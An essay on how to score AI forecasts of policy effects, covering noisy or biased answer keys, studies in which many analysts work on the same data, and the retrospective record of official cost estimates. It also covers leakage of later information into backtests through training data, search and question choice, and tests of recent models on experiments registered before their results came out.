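For example, suppose a law actually prevents 10 incidents and a forecaster predicted 14, so the true squared error is 16. A study of the law is equally likely to report 5 or 15, so it is right on average and has a standard error of 5. The forecaster's squared error measured against the study is 81 in the first case and 1 in the second, an average of 41. Subtracting 25, the square of the standard error, gives the true value of 16. In the individual cases, the corrected scores are 56 and −24. A squared error can't be negative, so the correction is only useful when averaged over many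 forecasts.

Vivalt applied this correction to AI forecasts of economics experiments. On 538 questions with known standard errors, it lowered the mean squared error of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, from 0.0236 to 0.0145, in squared standard deviations of the outcome. Nearly two fifths of the model's apparent error was noise in the experiments' estimates. The correction also lowered the error of a simple benchmark, which predicted the average effect found in the other papers, from 0.0414 to 0.0323. Because it subtracts the same amount from every forecaster's error on the same questions, the correction doesn't change their ranking, and the gap between the model and the benchmark stayed at 0.0178. But the model's error fell from 57% of the benchmark's to 45%.

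Bias is much worse than noise. Suppose the law still prevents 10 incidents, but the study has a poor comparison group and reports 18 on average, again with a standard error of 5. After the correction, a forecaster who said 10 can expect a score of 64, and one who said 18 can expect 0, so the accurate forecaster does much worse. A larger study would shrink the standard error but would not change these expected scores. The scorer can't subtract the bias without knowing its size, and anyone who knew its size would correct the study. AI systems may be especially likely to repeat the study's mistake and be rewarded for it, because a model could easily learn the bias from hundreds of papers with the same weak comparison.

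The correction also requires that the forecaster hasn't seen the study. A forecaster who repeats the published estimate scores 0 before the correction and −25 after it, which makes the forecast appear better than a perfect one.

### Same data, different answers

The standard error reflects chance variation in the data but not the analyst's choices. To see how much those choices affect the result, researchers give many teams the same data and question.

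For *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. They gave the teams immigration figures and an international survey covering 31 countries, with up to five waves between 1985 and 2016. They promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, whatever the result, so nobody needed a striking finding. The teams produced 1,253 usable statistical models. Slightly more than half of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 and supported it in 23, and in the other 12 they judged that the data couldn't test it.

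Neither expertise nor prior beliefs about immigration explained the differences in the teams' estimates. The organisers also catalogued the teams' decisions about data and modelling, but these decisions and the teams' characteristics together explained only 5% of the variation.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses. The survey asked about six areas, including jobs, pensions and housing, and immigration could mean the number of immigrants in a country or the yearly change. Immigration might well reduce support for unemployment benefits without affecting support for pensions. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Both points are reasonable, and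 a scorer can address Engzell's by naming the exact outcome and measure in the resolution criteria.

A later study in economics shows how far that helps. Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, asked 146 teams about one policy and one outcome. The policy was Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), an American programme of 2012 that protects some immigrants who arrived as children from deportation and lets them work. The teams estimated how much it raised the chance that an eligible person works full-time. Each did the task three times, with less freedom each time:

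| What the organisers fixed | Middle half of estimates (percentage points) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The policy, the outcome and the survey | 1.4 to 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Also the two groups to compare | 1.5 to 5.8 | 3.2 |
| Also a ready-cleaned dataset | 3.1 to 5.8 | 5.0 |

In the first round, most teams agreed that the effect was positive and fairly small, which is more encouraging than the result on immigration. But estimates ranged from −4.9 to 66 points, and even the middle half varied too much to be used for scoring. Suppose one AI system forecasts 2 points and another forecasts 5. The 2-point forecast wins easily if the answer key comes from a team at the lower edge of the middle half, but loses badly if it comes from a team at the upper edge.

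Subtracting the sampling variance does little to solve this problem. The median standard error in the first round was 0.7 points, a variance of about 0.5. If the middle of the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, the choice of team adds a variance of about 7.5, even without the extreme estimates.

Specifying the comparison groups didn't bring the teams' estimates closer together, mainly because only 20–25% of teams matched the definition on every point. Some departures were tiny, such as including people who arrived at age 16 when the limit was under 16. Using the cleaned dataset narrowed the range of the middle half of estimates and moved the median from 3 points to 5, but the fall in overall variance was not statistically significant. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because teams that use the same design share its flaws. A fixed design does at least let forecasters know in advance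 which number they have to predict.

Neither peer review nor a researcher's experience made a consistent difference to the estimates. The most reliable protection is probably to commission several analyses, score the forecast against their median, and report how the score varies across them. This used to be impractical. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports that an earlier exercise with 164 finance teams took about 27 person-years of volunteer work.

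AI agents make it easy to have the same data analysed many times, but their conclusions also differ. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) had many agents test the same hypothesis on the same data, varying the underlying model and the wording of the instructions. On all three datasets, independent runs often reached opposite conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, agents re-analysed ten published papers, and how well the conclusions held up varied widely from paper to paper. Every alternative analysis that overturned a conclusion had been rated valid by a separate check.

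This could give scorers an inexpensive measure of how fragile an answer key is, but the agents may not be independent of the literature they are checking. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) applies the approach to finance papers based on natural experiments, most of which were probably in the models' training data. The researchers could not tell whether an agent was analysing a paper afresh or reproducing what the model had learned in training. If the same model makes a forecast and helps to write the answer key, any bias it has will affect both and improve its score.

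### How well official forecasts have done

American agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of major rules before issuing them. The OECD's *Retrospective evaluation of chemical regulations* describes these estimates as hypotheses about a rule's effects, which later evaluation could test. Few people do these evaluations, but the existing ones are the best available record of how accurate human forecasts have been, which can be compared with the accuracy of AI forecasts.

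Harrington and colleagues found 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules with both an official cost estimate and a detailed later study. Most were American federal rules. They counted an estimate as accurate if the later figure fell within its stated error range or within 25% of it. Total costs came out as follows:

- 12 estimates were too high
- 2 were too low
- 5 were accurate
- 6 could not be determined

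Costs often came in below forecast because the rule achieved less than planned, so for many of these rules a low total doesn't show that regulation is cheaper than governments expect. Industry spent far less than forecast on a 1976 standard for coke ovens, for instance, mainly because many plants didn't fully comply. An evaluator who scored only total cost would miss that the benefits had also fallen short. Forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too high for 12 rules, too low for 6 and accurate for 7, and those by federal agencies showed no clear bias in either direction.

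Morgenstern's review covers 34 later comparisons, again with a 25% margin. None of the 12 cost estimates was accurate: 10 were too high and 2 too low. Of the 22 estimates of benefits or effectiveness, 10 were too high, 6 too low and 6 accurate. Nine of the ten cost overestimates come from two sources, efficiency standards for five household appliances and a wastewater loan fund in four states, so the ten are closer to two or three independent mistakes. In one of the underestimates, the price of the credits that fuel companies needed under a biofuel rule at times exceeded the EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400%, though speculation may have pushed the price up. Morgenstern declines to draw statistical conclusions from so few and such varied cases.

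Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, are even more sceptical. They call the earlier evidence of overestimated costs "largely suggestive", because the reviews were small, often covered the same rules and sometimes used rough stand-ins for the real costs. Their own review covers only 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules, and only a few of those studies address total cost. Their clearest finding is that, for nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in substantially different ways from those the agency had expected.

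An AI system could look skilful on this record with very little insight. A forecaster who always answered "less than the official estimate" would have been right on 12 of the 19 rules that had a clear verdict on total cost in Harrington and colleagues' sample. A fair test would need to compare the AI system with that simple strategy and require forecasts of amounts. Counting how many estimates were too high or too low doesn't distinguish a miss of 30% from a miss of 1,400%.

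The later figures are also estimates, and Harrington and colleagues say that one of the most contentious parts of producing them is deciding what would have happened without the rule. Fraas and colleagues recommend that agencies plan the later study when they adopt a rule, naming the outcomes, the method and the data they will need. Forecasts could then be scored against an answer that, though imperfect, comes from a method chosen before anyone saw the result.

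## Can an AI be tested on past policies it may have read about?

An evaluator could score an AI system's forecasts immediately by testing it on old policies whose effects have already been studied. In such a test, called a backtest or pastcast, the system forecasts past events as if their outcomes were unknown. For example, the evaluator could give the system the information available in 1986, ask how much the Montreal Protocol will cost, and compare the answer with later estimates. Economists have measured the effects of many old laws, so one backtest could score hundreds of forecasts, including forecasts of effects that took ten years to appear.

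Backtests suit ordinary statistical models. An economist fits a model to data up to 2005, forecasts 2006, adds the 2006 data and repeats. The model can't use the 2006 figure before the economist supplies it. But a large language model's training data already includes text about 2006, and training a new model for every year would be very expensive. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* likens language models to human traders, who can't be backtested because they can't forget past events such as the result of the Brexit vote.

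Later information can reach a language model through its training data, a search tool or the choice of questions. Paleka and colleagues give examples of all three.

### Results memorised in training

Policy is a hard case because papers about a famous reform state its effect, often in their opening lines. The policies with the best-established effects are therefore the ones whose effects a model is most likely to have memorised. For example, economists have reanalysed the LaLonde data, from an American job-training programme, so often that a large model can probably state the programme's estimated effect of $1,794 in extra earnings.

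*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) describes a test for this kind of recitation. The researchers disguised the job-training data, shifted the true effect by various amounts and asked an AI agent to estimate it. A model reciting from memory would have kept giving estimates near $1,794. The agent's estimates moved by about 80 cents for each dollar of shift, so it was analysing the data. This test doesn't work for forecasts, because forecasters aren't given data from after the policy, so there is nothing to shift.

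A simpler check is to ask the model for the answer directly. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), researchers gave a model the reference and main claim of a published paper, without its data, and asked for the size of the effect. They flagged the paper as possibly memorised if the answer came within 0.05 standard deviations of the published result. This is sensible for a model that will reanalyse data, but in a test of forecasting it would also flag accurate forecasts.

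Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) prove in *The Memorization Problem* that if an outcome was in a model's training data, the model's forecasts can't show how well it would have done without the answer, because any forecast is consistent with both skill and recall. Bad forecasts don't rule out recall, because the model may be imitating a forecaster who knows less. A model that fails to recall a result with one prompt might still recall it with another.

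Using only events from after the model's training cutoff is sound in principle, but the stated date is approximate. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues asked the model when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, although officials had announced the meeting only a week before it took place. They can't rule out a lucky guess, because newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October.

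Developers can also leak later information through the standing instructions they attach to a model. Anthropic's instructions for its Claude chatbot reportedly included the phrase "semiconductor export restrictions 2025", although the model's training data ended in November 2024. An evaluator testing the model on export controls as of late 2024 would have accidentally given it a clue. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated training cutoff, or counting only events after the model's release, since developers rarely change a model's weights after releasing it.

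### Telling a model to forget

Telling a model to ignore what it has read does not seem to make past policies usable as tests. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked it whether American economic growth would exceed 2.5% in particular quarters. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for later quarters that preceded its real cutoff. For quarters after that cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, though this figure is rough because there were only a handful of them. No economist forecasts growth with 98% accuracy, so the model was probably still drawing on what it had read about the years after 2010.

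Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, giving nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 477 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. About 200 of the questions resolved before every model's cutoff and the rest after all of the cutoffs. The models did much better on the earlier questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed 48% of this gap. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage makes knowledge of political events harder to suppress, which would make forecasts of major laws harder to test.

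The later questions might have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which came before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek's Brier score was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204. On questions resolved after both cutoffs, the models scored about the same, with GPT-5.1 slightly ahead. This is good evidence that most of DeepSeek's advantage came from having the answers in its training data.

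Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because the reasoning can leave out later events while the model's probabilities still reflect them. Under the same instruction, 98.8% of the reasoning from models trained to reason at length contained no reference to later events, yet these models had a larger gap than the others.

Later knowledge can affect how a model interprets evidence as well as its final answer. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that instructions to ignore later knowledge are least reliable when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might judge the article optimistic, while one that has read about the 2008 crash might judge it negative without mentioning the crash. Policy forecasts consist largely of causal judgments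 like this. If a model were asked to assess a mortgage regulation as if it were 2007, what it had read about later bank failures would probably still influence its answer.

Asking the model which outcomes it can recall is no safer. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions about American facts tied to specific dates, such as inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of the facts that simple guessing strategies could not get, compared with about 27% expected by chance. But it chose the option "I know this value" for only 38% of all the facts. When the prompt told it to answer as of a past date, the share of outcomes it claimed to know fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. An evaluator who kept only the questions the model claimed not to know would therefore keep many that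 it could answer from memory.

A more indirect test checks whether a model obeys an instruction to ignore later knowledge, and researchers can run it without knowing what the model has memorised. In *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), the model receives recent figures for growth, inflation and the American central bank's interest rate, and forecasts a year ahead. The prompt gives the date as, for example, May 2005 and tells the model not to use any knowledge from after May 2002. The researchers then change the date to one long after the model's release and leave the rest of the prompt the same. An obedient model should make the same forecasts both times. If the forecasts differ, the model is probably using what it read about 2005 and 2006. All three models they report on, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed the test.

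Failing this test is evidence of leakage, but Eliseev and Seleznev point out that passing it would not rule leakage out. The test would also be harder to interpret for policies, because a forecaster without leakage could have good reason to fail it. For example, it might expect a carbon tax to cut emissions more in 2045 than in 2005 because clean technology will be cheaper.

Eliseev and Seleznev also describe a bias that would remain even if knowledge of outcomes could be erased from a model. Training data includes speeches, policy documents and analyses from past years, so a model has plenty of background for a forecast dated 2005. It has no such background for the months after its release unless someone supplies it. A backtest with no leaked outcomes could therefore still overstate how well the model will forecast the effects of next year's laws.

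Evaluators can also change the text instead of the instructions. *Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models* (Engelberg, He and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that use a language model to remove names and other identifying details. But when Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the company, numbers, places and dates from a transcript of a call with investors, GPT-4o still identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the correct quarter. It also recognised Apple in all of the company's anonymised calls.

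Major policies are probably at least as recognisable. A treaty that phases out a refrigerant and restricts trade with countries outside it is obviously the Montreal Protocol, even if the evaluator changes its name. Removing those details would hide the treaty's identity, but the forecaster needs them to predict its effects.

### Search results from the future

AI forecasters usually search the web before answering, so a backtest also has to hide pages from after the forecast date. Many evaluators use an ordinary search engine's date filter for this. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, audited this practice on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, collecting roughly 100 pages for each. At least one page contained major information from after the cutoff for 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, and at least one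 revealed the answer for 41% on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

One of the questions was whether another country would join NATO before 2024, with a cutoff in November 2021. The search returned a page marked as last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining in 2023. In other cases, an old article had a sidebar linking to recent news. A page can also reveal the answer by not mentioning an event. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025 that listed no war.

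To measure the effect of leaks, El Lahib and colleagues gave an AI model different sets of pages for 93 questions from after its training cutoff. With clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as with no pages and barely better than answering 50% every time. With pages containing major leaks, it was 0.108, so all of the apparent skill came from the leaks. The search had found a page revealing the answer to each of these questions, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller.

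Backtests of policies that take years to show effects are especially vulnerable to leaks of later information, because old pages have had more time to change. Later information appeared in about 46% of the pages for questions with cutoffs in 2021 and 2022, but in about 27% for questions with cutoffs in 2025.

The ranking of search results can leak what mattered later, even if every page is old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018 and found the Wuhan Institute of Virology prominently displayed, as would be expected after the Covid-19 pandemic made it famous. A search for old articles on a bank regulation that later failed might similarly put the few that predicted the failure at the top.

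Checking each claim in a forecaster's argument catches some leaks. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split a model's written rationale into single claims and find the earliest date anyone could have known each one. They estimate each claim's influence by rerunning the model with different subsets of the claims. The leakage rate is the share of total influence that comes from claims no one could have known by the forecast date. If a forecast about a carbon tax rests on three claims with influences of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, and only the second could not have been known by the forecast date, the leakage rate is 0.15/0.40, or 37.5%.

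Zhang and colleagues first tried the measure on 827 questions that resolved after all three models' cutoffs. Without search, the leakage rate was at most 0.6%, as expected. With date-filtered search, it rose to 17–19%, and all of that leakage must have come from the retrieved pages. They then built TimeSPEC, a system that discards claims from after the forecast date, searches again and bases the final forecast only on claims that pass the check. On 1,942 older questions, it cut the leakage rate by 83–89% compared with search alone, and accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

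This makes claim checking a good filter for search results. It can't show that a forecast is free of memorised knowledge, because it examines only what the model writes, and Li and colleagues found that memorised knowledge can affect a model's probabilities without appearing in its reasoning. TimeSPEC restricts which claims go into the final prompt, but the forecast still comes from a model that has memorised the outcome.

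Saving the pages in advance is more secure. FutureSearch did this for Bench to the Future 2, which Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues describe in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (2026). The benchmark contains 1,417 questions from October 2025 that resolved by the end of December, with about 10,000 saved web pages for each question. AI agents search these pages as if they were the live web. About 23% of the questions concern regulatory and policy actions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score of the four ordinary agents, 0.131, and the test can detect differences in score as small as 0.004.

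Saved pages don't remove what a model learned in training, so the models must have training cutoffs before October 2025. Liptay and colleagues reported in April 2026, only four months after the last question resolved, that Claude Opus 4.7, which has a cutoff of January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after the questions were written. The benchmark's questions also resolve in under three months, and many of its policy questions are probably about whether an official will act, which is easier to settle than what the action will achieve.

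*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, using a frozen archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments. All nine models were older than the questions. Access to posts from before the forecast date improved the Brier scores of eight models. Qwen3-32B's score, for example, fell from 0.234 to 0.179 (lower is better). Search can therefore help even when it doesn't leak the outcome. But the main test set the forecast date one day before each market closed, a much shorter horizon than forecasting a law's effect five years ahead.

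### Questions chosen because of what happened

An evaluator can leak the answer through the choice of questions. Suppose that in 2026 an evaluator asks an AI system to predict, as if it were 2015, whether a country will repeal its carbon tax before 2035. If the evaluator includes only questions that have already resolved, the answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be settled until 2035. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test and at least 10% in another. They recommend using a question only if the evaluator could have verified every possible answer by now.

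Questions written from old news articles have a related problem, because news covers what happened more than what didn't. Paleka and colleagues report that even weak classifiers could score over 80% on one set of such questions by exploiting shortcuts in them.

Policies with measured effects are also an unrepresentative sample. A law repealed after a year never gets a five-year evaluation, and researchers may prefer to study policies that seem to have made a difference. A model that always predicted a noticeable effect could therefore score well on published evaluations without using any information about the policies. Evaluators can limit this bias by listing all the policies of a certain type before looking for studies of them, though many of those policies would then have no measured effect to score forecasts against.

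Even a carefully built archive can favour questions where the available evidence pointed to the right answer. Ye and colleagues kept only markets that an automated check rated as having strong evidence on Reddit, and the check measured how well the posts supported the outcome that occurred. This would tend to exclude markets where Reddit users were confidently wrong, which probably makes searching Reddit look more useful than it would be for a forecaster who doesn't yet know the outcome.

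### How old the model has to be

The safest backtest uses a model whose training ended before the forecast date. Suppose the effect takes h years to appear and researchers need another d years to measure and publish it. At the time of the test, the model's training data must then be at least h + d years old. For a test in December 2026, the latest usable cutoffs are:

| Time for the effect to appear | Results published at once | Results published a year later |
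|---|---|---|
| 1 year | December 2025 | December 2024 |
| 5 years | December 2021 | December 2020 |
| 10 years | December 2016 | December 2015 |

A model with a December 2025 cutoff can therefore be tested cleanly only on effects that appear within a year, and on hardly any that need a careful study afterwards. A five-year test needs a model like the original GPT-4, which has a September 2021 cutoff according to Lopez-Lira and colleagues. Under the stricter rule that only events after a model's release count, even GPT-4 is too new, because OpenAI released it in March 2023.

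Testing a recent model on a law from January 2021 whose five-year results came out in 2026 would measure how well it forecasts the last few months of a trend. The model hasn't read the final figure, but it has read almost five years of progress reports, news and early estimates. A legislator in 2021 had to forecast all five years. Experiments that keep their results private until publication avoid much of this problem, though they still need screening for contamination, as in Vivalt's study.

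Waiting doesn't solve the problem, because by the time evaluators can run five-year tests on models from 2025, policymakers will be consulting models from 2030.

An older model's score may be a poor guide to how well its successors forecast. When Liptay and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Pro and its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro the same research and prompt, the Brier score improved from 0.138 to 0.129 in a single update. Models get many such updates in five years, and there is no established way to estimate a current system's errors on five-year policy effects from GPT-4's. FutureSearch puts the practical limit for testing its own forecaster at a few months, because going back a year or more would mean using a much weaker generation of models.

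Older models could still help with narrower questions, such as how quickly accuracy declines as the forecast horizon lengthens. If GPT-4 predicted one-year effects well but was useless at five-year effects, that would be a reason for caution about its successors, though their accuracy might decline more slowly.

### Obscure policies and models from the past

Evaluators who want to test current models on long-run effects could use policies that few people have written about, which the models may recall less well. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o recalled share prices better for prominent companies than for others, and far less has been written about a town's parking reform than about the Montreal Protocol. An evaluator could also commission a new study of an old local policy, so that no published estimate existed when the model was trained.

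Even when a policy is obscure, the model may have read the underlying statistics or a local newspaper's verdict, and a result it can't recite may still influence its forecast. The model's stated cutoff doesn't help us judge what it has read. Qian and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B, with an official cutoff of December 2023, performed at chance on economic facts from after mid-2021. It could still have learned about laws from news in that later period without retaining monthly exchange rates, so the finding doesn't show that it knows nothing after mid-2021. Obscure policies are probably still the best available choice for a rough backtest of a current model. A good score on them would be weak evidence of skill, and weaker evidence of skill on major national laws, which differ from obscure policies in more than fame.

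The cleanest alternative is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date, short of inventing a world with no published history. Kelly (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, describes a series of such models with yearly versions from 2013 to 2024 and up to 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The 2013 version could forecast the effects of a law passed in 2014, and evaluators could score its forecast against ten years of results. These models perform nearly as well as ordinary models of the same size on standard language tests, but still trail them on several tasks.

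Even ordinary models of that size are far behind the leading systems. Eliseev and Seleznev describe existing date-limited models as several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones. Qian and colleagues tested three families of date-limited models on economic facts and found that accuracy was close to chance, even for years covered by the models' training data. A model that can't correctly state last year's inflation rate is unlikely to give a useful estimate of how a new tax will affect prices.

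Small date-limited models can do well on narrow tasks. In *NoLBERT Calls It*, Vatsal (2026) took a model trained on text from 1976 to 1995, adapted it to company earnings calls up to 2023, and used it to forecast which words executives would say on calls in 2025 and 2026. It did as well as models trained on modern text. Backtesting on years already covered by the models' training text inflated a modern rival's apparent skill 5.5 times as much as the date-limited model's. A date-limited model can thus show how much of the apparent skill in a backtest is hindsight. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) recommends a similar comparison, between a model trained on text up to 1999 and an ordinary one of about the same size.

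It is also hard to keep later text out of the training data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. When asked about 1936, the model named Franklin Roosevelt as president and listed several New Deal laws, so it could not be used for a clean test of New Deal forecasts. Such facts can get in through wrongly dated documents and modern introductions to old books. Levine and colleagues also used recent Claude models to train talkie to hold a conversation, and they acknowledge that this influences its behaviour.

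FutureSearch describes a proposal by the AI researcher Owain Evans to train a language model only on data up to 2019 and see whether it could predict events such as Covid-19. If a developer built such a model at the scale of today's leading systems, evaluators in December 2026 could ask it about laws passed in early 2020 and score more than six years of effects. That would be the most informative backtest anyone has suggested for slow policies. But the training run would be expensive, the model would have few commercial uses, and the developer would also have to keep everything written after 2019 out of the later stages of training.

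## How well do AI systems predict effects measured after their training ended?

Economists often file a description of a planned experiment in a public registry before they have any results. The description covers the intervention, the participants and the outcomes the researchers intend to measure. Most of these experiments are randomised. If the results come out after an AI model's training cutoff, an evaluator can give the model the description, ask how large the effect will be, and score the answer against the published estimate. Evaluators can test current models this way without a long wait, because the researchers have already measured the outcomes.

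Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto, ran a test of this kind on six models and reported the results in November 2026. The models could read the registered plans but could not search the web.

### From a registered plan to a scored question

Claude Opus 5 drafted the questions from the plans, and GPT-6 Astra checked them for clarity, units and duplicates. Neither model had the finished papers. The 39 papers yielded 14,103 questions. One question is how many percentage points a set of treatments in a pricing experiment will add to the chance that a visitor buys something from a shop.

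Most of those questions never got a score. Only 5,307 could be matched to results in the papers, and 3,171 of those had results that could be put on a common scale. Vivalt then removed figures that weren't treatment effects, a few questions about interactions, and about 1,500 questions whose closest result answered a slightly different question. The matches were checked without access to the forecasts, so this last exclusion could not be tilted in the models' favour. The main analysis uses the remaining 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

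A scorer can average errors across test scores, savings and sales by expressing each effect in standard deviations (SD) of its outcome. The SD measures how much the outcome varies from person to person. If half of all visitors buy something, the SD is 50 percentage points, so a treatment that adds 5 points has an effect of 0.1 SD.

To keep out leaked results, Vivalt tested each model only on papers released after its training cutoff, which meant January 2026 onward for GPT-5.5 and May 2026 onward for GPT-6 Astra. Findings often circulate before a paper does, so Vivalt also searched seminar abstracts, slides and news coverage, and dropped a paper if any of its results had appeared early. Vivalt had the models flag any result they recalled. They flagged none in the 39 remaining papers, but flagged some in papers that Vivalt had already excluded. This check is weak by itself, since Qian and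 colleagues found that models can produce facts even when their answers deny knowledge of them.

A better safeguard is to assume that each model's most accurate forecasts are contaminated. A model that had read a paper's result would forecast it with very little error, so Vivalt removed each model's most accurately forecast papers one by one, up to half the sample. Every model still beat the simple benchmark on the remaining papers.

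### How much error the models remove

Vivalt compares the models with two forecasters who know nothing about the study in question. One always predicts no effect, and the other always predicts the average effect in the other papers. The mean squared errors on papers from May 2026 onward, in squared SDs, were:

| Forecaster | All 862 questions (21 papers) | Corrected for sampling noise, 538 questions (19 papers) |
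|---|---|---|
| Always predicts zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |
| Mean of the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |

Before the correction, Astra's error was 47% lower than the error from always predicting zero and 39% lower than the error from predicting the other papers' mean. After the correction, which gives a better guide to skill, its error was 62% and 55% lower, respectively.

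Astra's median absolute error was 0.053 SD, or under 3 percentage points on a yes-or-no outcome that half of people have. Most of the effects were small, which made low errors easier to achieve. Using the mean of the other papers as the prediction gave a median error of only 0.082 SD.

A tougher benchmark is a meta-analysis, which averages earlier studies of the same intervention and outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment. Vivalt had data on 47 such combinations from earlier work. Predicting each study from the others of the same combination gave a mean squared error of 0.095, more than four times Astra's. But those older studies had found larger effects, which tend to produce larger prediction errors. After Vivalt rescaled the effects to match the size of those Astra predicted, the error fell to 0.035, and the gap between that and Astra's 0.021 could be due to chance (p = 0.12).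 No human forecasters answered Vivalt's questions, so the study can't show whether people would have done better.

The models were also fairly good at judging their own uncertainty. Vivalt asked each model for ranges that should contain the reported effect 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and those from GPT-5.1, the oldest model, did so 65% of the time. Effects with wider ranges were harder to predict. This is useful for deciding where to run a trial, since people would learn more from a trial on a question with a wide range.

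### A few papers carry much of the score

Squaring the errors gives large misses a lot of weight, and Vivalt reports that a few outlier papers largely determine the results. Astra's error ranges from 0.018 to 0.022 depending on which paper is left out. The lower figure implies that one of the 21 papers accounts for roughly a fifth of the total error.

Unusual papers affect the benchmarks even more. Across all 36 papers from January onward, GPT-5.5 had 62% less error than always predicting zero, but only 39% less when the four papers released in January are excluded. Calculating back from Vivalt's averages gives a mean squared error on those four papers of about 0.34 for always predicting zero and about 0.03 for GPT-5.5. The four include a trial of supervised Khan Academy lessons in Indian schools, which has "massive learning gains" in its title. Leakage is unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's low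 error, because GPT-5.1, whose training ended in September 2024, scored about 0.04 on the same papers.

The models apparently predicted some very large effects. That may be the most valuable skill a policy forecaster can have, and it is encouraging that even the oldest model showed it. But adding four papers moved the headline figure from 39% to 62%, so it isn't a stable measure, and I expect next year's papers to move it again.

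Some of the plans also helped forecasters by reporting pilot results. The plan for an audit of nursing-home admissions, for example, said that its pilot had found racial gaps of 11 to 20 percentage points. That audit and a trial of news subscriptions in Brazil, whose plan also reported pilot figures, supply 594 of the 862 questions, but Vivalt weights papers equally, so they count as only two of 21 papers. Sixteen papers remain after excluding those whose plans contained pilot findings, made-up example results or statistics that Vivalt had to delete. On these, Astra's error was still about half that of always predicting zero, so pilot results don't explain its performance.

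### Right order, wrong size

In a 2026 study in *Nature*, the Harvard psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict 469 effects measured in 70 American survey experiments with about 119,000 participants. They described imaginary respondents to GPT-4, had it answer as each of them would under each version of the experiment, and took the difference between versions as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, including in studies unpublished at the model's training cutoff, and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. However, a forecaster can rank effects well and still get their sizes badly wrong.

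Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. This mistake increases the squared error without lowering the correlation. If a forecaster always predicts exactly twice the true effect τ, the correlation is perfect, but the squared error is (2τ − τ)² = τ², the same as for someone who always predicts zero. A legislator could use these forecasts as they are to choose between two versions of a reminder letter, but not to decide whether either letter is worth the postage.

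If the exaggeration is consistent, an evaluator can estimate it from earlier studies and shrink new forecasts to match, in this case by halving them. Forecasts from the newer models in Vivalt's study, which predicted effects directly instead of simulating respondents, need much less shrinking. For each additional 0.10 SD that Astra predicted, the reported effect was about 0.086 SD larger. The two studies used different models, methods and experiments, so it isn't clear which of these made the difference.

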